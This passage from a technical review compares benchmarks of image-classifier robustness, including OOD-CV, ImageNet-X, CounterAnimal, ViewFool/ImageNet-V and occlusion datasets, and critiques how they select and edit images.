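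Comparisons between columns are safer when the objects and the scene are the same. CLIP's accuracy is 25 points lower when objects tip sideways than when they turn around, which is good evidence that unusual orientations cause errors, at least on rendered objects. The lighting scores can't be compared this way, because Bordes and colleagues varied the light in a different scene, an opera house, and most of the lights were coloured.

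Whether exact control is worth the loss of realism depends on the property being changed. ImageNet-E rotates a flat cut-out within the picture, so it can't show the back of a dog. A renderer can, so it is better for changing pose and camera angle, and for finding viewpoints that cause a model to fail. Diffusion models are more practical for weather and style, because snow and fog are hard to render convincingly and rendering requires a three-dimensional model for every new class. For backgrounds, ImageNet-E seems the best compromise of the four, because the animal's pixels come from a real photograph and the control shows how much damage the editing does.

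### Robust models or weak edits

Accuracy drops less on edited images than on sets selected for difficulty. ResNet-50 loses about 6 points on LANCE, 13 on ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds and nearly 20 at CNS-Bench's highest strength, while ViT-B/16 loses 60 on ImageNet-D. Selection could explain most of this difference. ResNet-50 must have switched from a correct to an incorrect answer on at least 13% of ImageNet-E's photographs, or about 580, when the background became busier. It would score zero on a benchmark of only those photographs, even though the edits would be the same.

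A small drop in accuracy can also hide many changed answers. If an edit turns 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 6 points. Prabhu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also measuring how much the model's confidence in the correct class rises or falls.

Some edits are weak. At a strength of 1 on CNS-Bench, people could clearly see the shift in only 24% of pictures, so ResNet-50's 2-point loss there is almost no evidence about its robustness. Li and colleagues kept the edits in ImageNet-E mild so that the pictures would stay close to ImageNet. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 50.1% to 35.3% but raised its average accuracy on ImageNet-E from 62.1% to 77.2%. Most of that gain matches a gain on the unedited photographs. A high score on ImageNet-E is therefore poor evidence that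 a model will do well on very different images.

A weaker model's drop in accuracy can show how strong an edit is. ResNet-50 loses 21 points when the animal is shrunk to 5% of the picture, so the edit is not trivial, and EfficientNet-L2's loss of 5 points on the same pictures suggests that it is robust to small objects. On CNS-Bench, CLIP loses 5 points and ResNet-50 nearly 20, but these results don't support the same conclusion about CLIP because it helped to choose the pictures.

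Another way to check generated images is to compare them with real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise ten kinds of object and tested it on generated snow, rain and fog. Its accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and then declined, but even at 3.0 it was higher than the 68% the model scored on real photographs taken in bad weather. They attribute the difference to other problems in the photographs, such as low image quality and partly hidden objects. The generated weather may also be too mild, and their comparison does not separate the two explanations.

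## Real photographs sorted by pose, shape, texture, background and weather

Some researchers avoid the problems of generated and rendered images by collecting real photographs and sorting them by what is unusual about them. This method can't produce counterfactual pairs, which are images that differ in only one respect. Nobody can photograph the same car at the same moment in sunshine and in snow, so the researchers have to compare photographs of different cars.

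### Why isolating a factor is always approximate

When researchers compare usual photographs with unusual ones, the drop in accuracy has two parts:

acc(f, usual) − acc(f, unusual) = effect of the factor + effect of every other difference

Researchers have isolated the nuisance factor only if the second part is close to zero. It rarely is with sorted photographs, because factors occur together. Snow whitens the background, dulls the light and may bury a car's wheels. A car lying on its roof is probably in a ditch or a scrapyard, so its background is unusual too. People who sort the photographs can discard those with a second unusual property, but they will miss some.

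### OOD-CV: one unusual property per photograph

In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) sorted photographs of ten kinds of rigid object: aeroplanes, bicycles, boats, buses, cars, chairs, dining tables, motorbikes, sofas and trains. Models train on 8,532 photographs from PASCAL3D+, an older collection that records each object's orientation in three dimensions. A property counts as out of distribution, the "OOD" in the title, if those photographs lack it.

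The researchers searched the internet for an object plus an odd attribute, such as "car+hotdog" or "motorbike+batman". They discarded photographs with no unusual property or with several, and sorted the rest by whether the shape, texture, background or weather was unusual. They also divided PASCAL3D+ so that the training and test photographs did not overlap in pose or shape. Three annotators then removed training photographs that looked too much like test ones. Each new photograph took about 15 minutes to annotate, mostly because annotators had to line up a 3D model with the object, and at least two other people checked the result.

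In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the search to Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and increased the number of new photographs from 2,632 to 7,983. They also added 5,779 images with occlusion, which they made by pasting cut-out animals, plants and people onto photographs to cover 40% to 60% of the object and part of its surroundings.

Both versions cover three tasks. Classifiers name the object in a picture cropped to it. Detectors draw boxes around objects in the whole picture and are scored by mean average precision, which rewards finding every object and penalises false alarms. Pose estimators must predict an object's orientation to within 30 degrees. The table gives percentage scores for a common network on each task.

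| Unusual property | Classification, first version | Classification, v2 | Detection, v2 | Pose estimation, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 83.9 | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| Shape | 73.2 | 68.7 | 34.9 | 43.5 |
| Pose | 73.8 | 76.1 | 30.4 | 45.2 |
| Texture | 76.2 | 67.6 | 34.6 | 51.4 |
| Background | 78.7 | 65.1 | 27.0 | 50.8 |
| Weather | 69.2 | 71.5 | 28.3 | 49.5 |
| Occlusion | – | 58.5 | 10.0 | 41.6 |

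The pose-estimation scores are identical in the two papers for everything except occlusion, so they presumably come from the smaller collection.

The classification results depend heavily on which photographs the researchers happened to find. Both classification columns are for a ResNet-50. In the first version, unusual weather lowered its score the most (16 points) and unusual backgrounds the least (6.5 points), and Zhao and colleagues inferred that the classifier did not rely much on context. In the second version, backgrounds lowered its score by 18.8 points, more than anything except occlusion, and weather by only 12.4. The first version has about 500 photographs per property, so chance should shift a score by only about 2 points, and the added background photographs must be harder. Each drop therefore applies to one collection of unusual backgrounds and is weak evidence about unusual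 backgrounds in general.

The mix of objects also differs between the groups. Chairs, dining tables and sofas make up 51% of the photographs with unusual textures, 22% of the ordinary ones and 6% of those with unusual weather, since people rarely photograph furniture outdoors. If classifiers confuse chairs with sofas more often than boats with buses, the results will overstate the harm from unusual textures and understate the harm from unusual weather. Reporting the performance drops separately for each kind of object would remove this problem.

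Cropping makes the classification and detection scores hard to compare. It removes most of the background from the classifier's input, which probably reduces the effect of an unusual setting. Detectors receive the whole image, and in the first version unusual backgrounds cut their score from 72.6 to 35.6 under an easier scoring rule.

Occlusion had the largest effect on all three tasks. Zhao and colleagues write that ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by 15.4 points, but the accuracies they report differ by 25.4. Some of the drop may come from the pasting, since a cut-out cow in front of a bus has unnatural edges and is also a recognisable object.

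Two unusual properties together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the second version, an odd pose lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.8 points and an odd background by 18.8, a total of 26.6, but photographs with both lowered it by 40.4. This makes sorting errors more serious, because if some of the photographs filed under "background" also show an odd pose that the sorters missed, they could account for a good part of the measured drop.

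### What augmentation and larger networks fixed

Data augmentation means altering training pictures so that a network sees more variety. One method, AugMix, blends each picture with distorted copies of itself. In the first version of OOD-CV, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 4 to 6 points on unusual textures, backgrounds and weather, but made almost no difference on shape and pose. Zhao and colleagues concluded that augmentation helps with appearance but not with geometry. This makes sense because distorting a picture's colours does not show the network an object from a new angle.

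Only half of that conclusion held in the larger collection. Accuracy on shape and pose still hardly changed, but the gain on textures disappeared (−0.5 points) and the gain on backgrounds shrank to 1.7 points. Accuracy on weather improved by 3 points. A newer method, PixMix, gave similar results, gaining 4.1 points on weather and less than 2 on everything else. Results on geometry were more promising in pose estimation, where NeMo, a network that explicitly represents each object's 3D shape, lost less accuracy on unusual shapes and poses than a standard network.

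There is little evidence on the effect of model size. ResNet-50 was 4 to 7 points more accurate than MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, on every part of the second version, but their accuracy dropped by nearly the same amount (15.2 points each on shape, for example). Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a small vision transformer, made no clear difference either. All three networks are tiny compared with foundation vision models, and all learned the ten categories from the benchmark's own training photographs. The results are therefore weak evidence about zero-shot CLIP models or the multimodal language models for which other researchers have made a question-answering version of OOD-CV.

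### ImageNet-X: labelling the photographs that already exist

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labels what is unusual about existing photographs, covering all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and 12,000 training images. Annotators compared each image with three typical members of its class, the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They ticked every difference on a list of 16, including pose, background, colour, texture, lighting, size, partial view, blocking by another object, and subcategory (an untypical breed or type), and then described the main difference in words.

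The dataset does not isolate individual factors, because most images differ from the typical ones in several ways. Annotators marked pose for 80% of validation images and background for 71%. The researchers therefore kept one main factor per image, using a language model to find which marked factor best matched the written description.

They summarise a model's weaknesses with an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

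A ratio of 1 means the model misclassifies those images as often as any others. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy overall had ratios of 2.0 to 2.1 for texture, occlusion and subcategory, so it misclassified about a third of those images, compared with 16% of all images.

After testing about 2,200 models, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues concluded that models fail for largely the same reasons whatever their architecture, training method or amount of training data. Most struggled with texture, subcategory, objects blocking the view, multiple objects and shape, and most did comparatively well on pose, background, colour and lighting. Models with more training data were more accurate on every factor. Techniques meant to improve robustness made no significant difference.

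The good results on pose in ImageNet-X are consistent with those of OOD-CV, which tests poses that the training photographs lack. ImageNet-X mostly measures ordinary variation, since a dog that faces left counts as different in pose when the three typical dogs face right.

The agreement among the 2,200 models is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all of them were tested on the same images and some groups are tiny. "Multiple objects" is the main factor for 41 images and "object blocking" for 80. If a few of the 41 have bad labels, every good model will appear to have trouble with multiple objects. Bad labels seem to be part of the explanation. When the researchers checked ImageNet's original labels against the ImageNet-ReaL relabelling, the original labels were least accurate on the factors where models did worst, and about as accurate on each factor as the best models.

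Two models with similar error ratios may still miss different images. For a finer comparison, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks the images in each class by how strongly they show a misleading cue that usually accompanies the object, then measures how much accuracy in that class falls when the cue is weak. Across pairs of 89 models, these drops had an average correlation of 0.69, so models tend to depend on such cues for the same classes, though with a good deal of variation.

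In controlled training runs with a ResNet-50, randomly changing the colours of training images lowered the ImageNet-X error ratios for colour and brightness but raised the ratio for pose, which Youbi Idrissi and colleagues call a spill-over effect. But these ratios are relative to the network's overall error rate. When every image has one main factor, the average of the ratios, weighted by the number of images, is always 1, so a lower ratio for colour has to raise the ratio for something else. A network could make as many mistakes on poses as before and still get a higher error ratio for pose. Accuracy on each factor would be a better test of the spill-over.

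### CounterAnimal: animals in common and uncommon places

OOD-CV and ImageNet-X define what is unusual relative to PASCAL3D+ and ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that such tests overstate CLIP's robustness, because a model trained on billions of web images may have learned different shortcuts from an ImageNet classifier. They built CounterAnimal to find the shortcuts that CLIP uses.

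The researchers downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal was small or largely hidden. They labelled each background as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water or sky. For each animal, they measured the accuracy of a single small CLIP model, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from LAION, on each background. If accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "common" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the "uncommon" group. The dataset has 7,174 common and 5,926 uncommon photographs of 45 animals.

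The surrogate recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 88% against the sky to 42% in trees.

The table gives results for some of the models when they chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. DataComp and DFN are web collections filtered more strictly than LAION. The last column is for a second version of the benchmark, in which an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 replaced the original surrogate.

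| Model and training data | Common (%) | Uncommon (%) | Drop | Drop, ResNet-50 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (the surrogate) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
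| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 384 pixels, DFN-5B | 90.2 | 83.7 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Larger CLIP models lose less accuracy. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model. Better data helps about as much. A ViT-L/14 loses 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B and 9.4 when trained on DataComp. More data of the same kind hardly helps. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs reduced the drop by 1.6 points for ViT-L/14 and 0.9 for ViT-B/16. Drops naturally shrink as accuracy rises, but Wang and colleagues report that these patterns also hold for effective robustness.

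They also conclude that ImageNet-trained models are more robust than CLIP on these photographs, but the averages overstate the advantage. ResNet-50 and the LAION-2B ViT-L/14 have nearly the same accuracy on common backgrounds and nearly the same drop on uncommon ones. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 are equally accurate on common backgrounds, but the ViT-B/16's drop is 5 points smaller.

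To explain why CLIP learns backgrounds, the paper includes a proof for a simplified model with two classes and linear encoders. Each image has an animal signal of average strength 1 and variance σ², and a background signal of strength μ that almost always agrees with the animal during training. If μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2, the model misclassifies about half or more of the images in which the two disagree. Because real encoders are not linear, the researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on nine kinds of object, each paired with a particular background colour in 80% of the training pictures. On pictures with other colour pairings, the model's score fell from 71% to 21% with CLIP's training method and to 1% with ordinary classifier training. A ResNet-50, however, scored 1% with CLIP's method and 5% with classifier training. Training a model to match images to captions does not seem to reliably prevent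 it from relying on backgrounds.

### The objection that CLIP's errors chose the backgrounds

The benchmark classes backgrounds as uncommon based on the accuracy of one CLIP model, the surrogate, so CLIP models were bound to do badly on them. The selection is less extreme than ImageNet-A's, because the benchmark includes whole groups of photographs, even those the surrogate got right. But picking the best and worst of several backgrounds for each animal exaggerates the surrogate's drop in accuracy. Two other CLIP models with the same architecture lose about 24 points, compared with the surrogate's 30. The surrogate loses only 23.5 with 80 averaged prompts instead of the single prompt used in the selection, so about 6 or 7 points of its drop seem to come from choosing backgrounds with that model and prompt.

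Wang and colleagues reply that they intended to find CLIP's weaknesses, and that the same procedure finds other models' weaknesses too. To show this, they repeated it with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In that test, the ImageNet models have the larger drops and the CLIP models look more robust. The researchers take this as evidence that the two families learn different shortcuts.

That may be true, but the reversal also supports the objection. If the ranking depends on which model was used to choose the backgrounds, CounterAnimal can't show which family is more robust overall. *From What to How* (2025) illustrates the same problem with the opposite result. It finds CLIP more robust to misleading cues than linear classifiers, but its test images include 50 cues already known from ImageNet.

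The last column of the table is a better defence of CounterAnimal than the reversal. The ViT-L/14 models from OpenAI and LAION-2B lose about as much accuracy on backgrounds chosen with ResNet-50 as on those chosen with CLIP, and three of the strongest CLIP models lose slightly more. Their drops therefore can't be due mainly to the use of a CLIP model as the surrogate. The ImageNet models' drops change much more, by 5 to 12 points.

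The researchers also reply that if CLIP learned its shortcuts from web data, the "common" backgrounds should appear more often there. They counted backgrounds in the 100 LAION-5B images most relevant to each animal's name. The common background appeared more often for 36 of the 44 animals they list, less often for seven, and equally often for one. Arctic foxes were among the seven, appearing on snow 23 times and on grass, the supposedly uncommon background, 26 times. Many of the counts are very small (a single flamingo on water and none against the sky), but overall they support the researchers' explanation. Choosing the backgrounds by frequency from the start would have avoided the objection.

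### How much of the drop the background explains

Even if the backgrounds were chosen neutrally, the two groups could differ in other ways. *Concept Regions Matter* tries to measure this by hiding parts of each photograph from CLIP and checking which parts its answer depended on. An OpenAI-style ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the uncommon one, a difference of 14.5 points. The share of errors based mainly on the background was nearly the same in both groups, at 6.2% and 7.3%, and such errors can explain only 1 to 1.4 points of the difference. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

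The background could still cause errors, though. A model may look at a white bear on grass and call it another kind of bear because there is no snow to suggest the right answer. The method would still record that the model was looking at the bear. The same paper's edited images suggest that the background has a large effect. When an image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, with almost no change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that people rated how well the editing had preserved the objects at 4.86 out of 5, so damaged objects probably account for little of the average drop.

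Some recent work uses CounterAnimal's photographs to develop methods instead of ranking models. *SwordBench* trains and validates its tools for steering image representations on the common group. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the photographs to build a harsher test. A classifier learns to separate two similar animals, each shown in only one kind of place, and then has to recognise them with the places swapped. A classifier that has learned only the places would get every swapped photograph wrong. The paper warns that with so few photographs, results can depend heavily on how the photographs happen to be split between training and validation.

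## Unusual viewpoints and hidden parts

Few real photographs show a chair from underneath, but with a 3D model of the chair, researchers can put the camera anywhere. What a model's failure means then depends on the kind of viewpoint:

- A rare viewpoint seldom appears in photographs. A bus seen from directly above is an example.
- An adversarial viewpoint is one that a search program found because a particular model fails there. It may be rare, or only slightly different from an ordinary view.
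- An uninformative viewpoint hides what anyone would need to identify the object. A frying pan seen edge-on, with its handle pointing away, could be almost any flat thing.

A mistake on an uninformative viewpoint does not indicate a weakness in the model. But every model fails at such viewpoints, so a program that searches for errors may well end up there unless something prevents it.

### How ViewFool finds viewpoints

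Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, describe a way to search for adversarial viewpoints of real objects:

1. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, learns an object's shape and appearance from about 100 pictures taken from different positions. A NeRF is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and gives the colour and density there. To draw a pixel, a program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and adds up the colours along it, giving less weight to points behind something dense.
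2. Six numbers describe the camera, three for its rotation and three for its position. The researchers limit each number to a range meant to keep the object recognisable to people.
3. The program starts with a bell-shaped distribution over these six numbers. It draws 50 cameras from the distribution, renders the object from each, and runs the classifier on the results.
4. It shifts the distribution towards cameras that caused larger errors, then draws again. It does this 100 times.

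The program looks for the distribution p that maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

where v is a camera drawn from p, R(v) is the rendered picture, and L is large when the classifier f is wrong about the label y. H is the entropy of p, which grows as the distribution spreads out, and λ sets how much spread is worth. Without the entropy term, p would shrink towards the single worst camera. With λ at 0.01, the standard deviation of one rotation angle was about 22 degrees, compared with 5 degrees at zero.

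The researchers had practical reasons for searching for a distribution of viewpoints rather than a single one. Nobody can hold a real camera in exactly the position that a program specifies, so a failure that disappears when the camera moves a few degrees is of little use. NeRF images also contain small flaws, and a flaw that misleads the classifier from one position is unlikely to do so from a range of positions. Searching more widely also avoids getting stuck at a mediocre solution, and the resulting viewpoints usually mislead other classifiers more often than those from a single-viewpoint search.

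Dong and colleagues tried the method on 100 3D models of everyday objects. A ResNet-50 misclassified about 19% of the pictures used to train the NeRFs, 54% of renderings from random viewpoints within the limits, and 89% of renderings from the optimised distributions. At the viewpoint in the centre of each distribution, it misclassified 98% of objects rendered by the NeRF and 91% of those rendered from the original 3D model. Flaws in the NeRF therefore seem to explain only a small part of the errors.

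They also photographed eight real objects with a phone, ran the search, and filmed each object from around the viewpoint the search had found. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, including a pineapple and a toy-sized school bus. It misclassified no frames of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

### ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+

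ImageNet-V consists of 10,000 of these renderings, 100 for each of the 100 3D models, generated using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and set against a plain white background. Of 40 classifiers trained on ImageNet, most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the objects, but the best on ImageNet-V, a large vision transformer, scored 49.9%. Methods that help with image corruptions or adversarial noise did not help much here.

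These results come from only 100 objects, so one odd 3D model can account for 1% of the score. The formula doesn't reward recognisable viewpoints, so only the camera limits guard against uninformative ones.

The scores also combine the effect of rare viewpoints with that of the search. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives error rates that help separate the two. The table shows the percentage of pictures each classifier got wrong.

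| Classifier | Random viewpoints | Viewpoints found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.2 | 95.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 92.1 |
| DeiT-B | 32.3 | 80.6 |
| Swin-B | 19.9 | 74.0 |

ResNet-50 often misclassifies objects even from random viewpoints. Swin-B is correct on four fifths of these viewpoints, but the search still finds ones where the model fails about three quarters of the time. As with SD-NAE, the success rate of a search is therefore poor evidence of how often a model fails on inputs that were not found by searching for failures.

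GMVFool, the search method in this second paper, replaces the single bell-shaped distribution with a mixture of several, because an object's bad viewpoints can fall in several separate regions. A faster kind of NeRF cuts the time per object from 8 hours to 3 minutes. Ruan and colleagues used GMVFool, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, to build ImageNet-V+, which has 100,000 images of 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes. The best of the 40 ImageNet classifiers scored 29.4% on it.

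A longer version of the paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds zero-shot image-text models. It measures how far their accuracy drops from its ImageNet level, and also reports their accuracy on other views of the 3D objects, which allows a fairer comparison. The last column of this table is the difference between the previous two.

| Model | ImageNet | 3D objects, ordinary views | ImageNet-V+ | Matched drop |
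|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72.7 | 58.6 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.9 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 48.5 | 27.7 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 73.9 | 76.4 | 50.1 | 26.3 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 77.4 | 83.8 | 57.9 | 25.8 |

Larger models' advantage on ImageNet-V+ seems to come mostly from recognising its synthetic objects better from any side, although the paper concludes that larger models are more robust to viewpoint. Accuracy drops from ImageNet to ImageNet-V+ by 43.5 points for the smallest model in the table and 19.5 for the largest. But when the baseline is ordinary views of the 3D objects, the drop is 29 points for the smallest model and 26 for the largest.

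### Training on varied viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues also used the search to train classifiers. Their program alternates between finding viewpoints that mislead the current classifier and training it on images from those viewpoints and ordinary ImageNet photographs. They trained on nine tenths of their 1,000 objects and tested on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent on viewpoints found by a GMVFool search.

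| Extra training views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 29.1 |
| Typical viewpoints | 19.3 | 46.5 |
| Random viewpoints | 33.5 | 67.3 |
| Adversarial viewpoints | 59.6 | 83.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed within half a point. For ViT-B/16, random viewpoints provided most of the gain without any search.

On ImageNet-V+, the same training raised ViT-B/16 from 11.8% to 75.5%. The second figure is probably inflated, because the training set was drawn from the same 1,000 objects that ImageNet-V+ shows, and the model had most likely trained on about 900 of them. On ImageNet-V, which has different objects, a ResNet-50 gained 10.8 points. It gained 1.5 points on both ObjectNet's photographs and ImageNet-R's paintings and toys, so the small improvement on ObjectNet may not be due to viewpoint.

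*Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to CLIP-style models. The researchers rendered 3D models and took frames from videos to collect 4.6 million pictures of nearly 100,000 objects, each shown from many angles. A multimodal language model captioned the pictures. It also made mistakes on unusual views, so the researchers included the correct category in its prompt.

Their training keeps CLIP's task of matching pictures to captions and adds a second one. For each object, the method averages the image vectors of all its views, finds the five views whose vectors are furthest from that average, and trains the network to bring them closer to it. Using only these five views saves computation and changes the rest of the model less. The method adjusts 12 million of the 428 million parameters in a ViT-L/14 model.

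The next table shows zero-shot accuracy before and after this tuning for a small model and the strongest of the larger models. MetaCLIP is a CLIP-style model trained on 2.5 billion image-text pairs from the web, and MIRO is a dataset of objects photographed from many angles.

| Test set | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | After tuning | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1 | 59.5 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
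| ImageNet-V | 54.4 | 61.9 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 46.9 | 52.8 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| MIRO | 33.0 | 35.4 | 48.1 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0 | 50.3 | 81.8 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.6 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 64.4 |

The gains are largest on ImageNet-V+, whose objects come from a collection that also supplied some of the training data. MetaCLIP's accuracy on the real photographs of unusual poses fell slightly. Ruan and colleagues describe the losses on other kinds of shift as minimal, averaging 2.6 points for the small OpenCLIP model. But that average includes an 8-point gain on ImageNet-O, which partly offsets losses of 11 points on ImageNet-R and 8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

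### How people compare on unusual poses

Researchers have to show odd views to people to find out whether the views are uninformative. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) did this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 3D models of 51 kinds of object. They rendered each object upright and in 180 random rotations on a plain background, then sorted the rotations by whether a large EfficientNet recognised the object. The final test had 147 pictures: 51 upright, 51 rotated ones that EfficientNet got right, and 45 rotated ones it got wrong.

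For each picture, people and models chose between the correct name and one wrong name that EfficientNet had rated highly. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others saw it for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed each picture as a mask. Everyone then saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

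| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With enough time, people lost no accuracy when the objects were rotated, while the vision networks lost more than 30 points. The artificial look of the pictures probably didn't cause this drop, since the same networks scored 91% to 100% when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees. Choosing between two names makes the task easier for people, who can look for signs of a stretcher once they know that the answer is either "stretcher" or "matchstick". Without those options, they might not recognize the object in some of these poses.

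The way the test's poses were selected somewhat exaggerates the networks' problem. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, but those failures make up 47% of the rotated pictures in the test. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the rotations that EfficientNet recognised and 54.2% on the others. Weighting the two groups by how often they occur among random poses would raise the networks' overall score from 67% to roughly 76%. That is still far below the score of people, who did about equally well on both groups.

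Gemini is the exception among the models. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may compare both names with the picture, as a person might, or that it trained on more rotated objects. They add that the 3D models came from a public website, so Gemini may have seen them in training. Google has published too little about Gemini's training to settle the matter. Other multimodal models did much worse. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, below chance, though the researchers counted any answer outside the two options as wrong.

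People's accuracy fell to 70% at 40 milliseconds, which suggests that recognising a rotated object takes processing that an upright one mostly does not need. Signals travel through the visual system largely in one direction for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, and feedback between its areas comes later. Noise shown after 40 milliseconds may interrupt this feedback. People had recovered much of their accuracy at 150 milliseconds, probably too soon for eye movements to have helped.

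There is only weak evidence that networks fail because they process a picture in a single pass, like a person who gets only a glimpse. The networks' errors matched each other's significantly more than they matched those of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. All five networks mistook the stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while most people got it right at a glance. People had more trouble with jellyfish, which resemble lampshades in outline. SigLIP, which also processes each picture in a single pass, reached 84%, and the Gemini models came close to people's best score while answering in a word or two, without writing out any reasoning.

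Newer versions have since replaced all the multimodal models in this test. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tests a related but different skill, combining several pictures of one scene. It reports that both open and proprietary models have trouble matching objects across views and noticing when two views are inconsistent. A model could fail at these tasks and still recognise an upside-down chair in a single picture.

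### Partly hidden objects

Turning an object hides some of its parts, and so does putting something in front of it. The occluded fraction measures how much is missing:

occluded fraction = hidden area of the object / area it would cover if nothing blocked it

When a researcher pastes an occluder onto a photograph, a program can calculate exactly how much of the object is hidden, and the original photograph serves as a control. But pasted occluders, such as those in OOD-CV-v2, look unnatural and appear in places where nothing would normally be. Real occluders avoid this problem, but someone has to estimate how much of the object they hide. They also tend to occur in crowded scenes, so a half-hidden sheep may be harder to recognize for other reasons, such as the presence of other sheep.

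Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) compared natural and artificial occlusion in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* Their dataset, IRUO, has about 88,000 pictures of 23 classes, mostly animals, cropped from video frames. The videos came with labels marking each object as fully visible, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. The researchers fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on fully visible objects only, then tested them at all three levels. To create artificial occlusion, they pasted boxes, textures and cut-out objects onto the fully visible test pictures.

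| Network | Fully visible | Over half hidden, real | Over half hidden, black box | Over half hidden, pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B with Mixup | 89.4 | 59.7 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 46.8 | 54.0 | 41.3 |
| ViT-B | 80.0 | 47.7 | 25.8 | 35.4 |

Swin-B's accuracy fell 30 points under real occlusion but only 10 under black boxes of similar coverage. Some of that difference must come from the crowded scenes, because the real occluders appear in different pictures from the boxes. ViT-B lost far more accuracy to the boxes than to real occlusion.

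Kassaw and colleagues conclude that pasted occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones for ranking models. A statistical test supports them in that the rankings agree much more than random ones would, but rankings can pass this test and still disagree about individual models. ViT-B ranked eighth of 14 on lightly hidden real objects and last with every kind of pasted occluder. An earlier study with people, *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019), also warned that a model can handle plain masks without being robust to real occlusion.

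For their human baseline, Kassaw and colleagues asked 20 people to each classify 200 pictures from a subset of 552. They guided people through a category tree so nobody had to remember all 23 categories, and dropped the two least accurate participants. All figures below are for this subset and for real occluders.

| Viewer | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | Over half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
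| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
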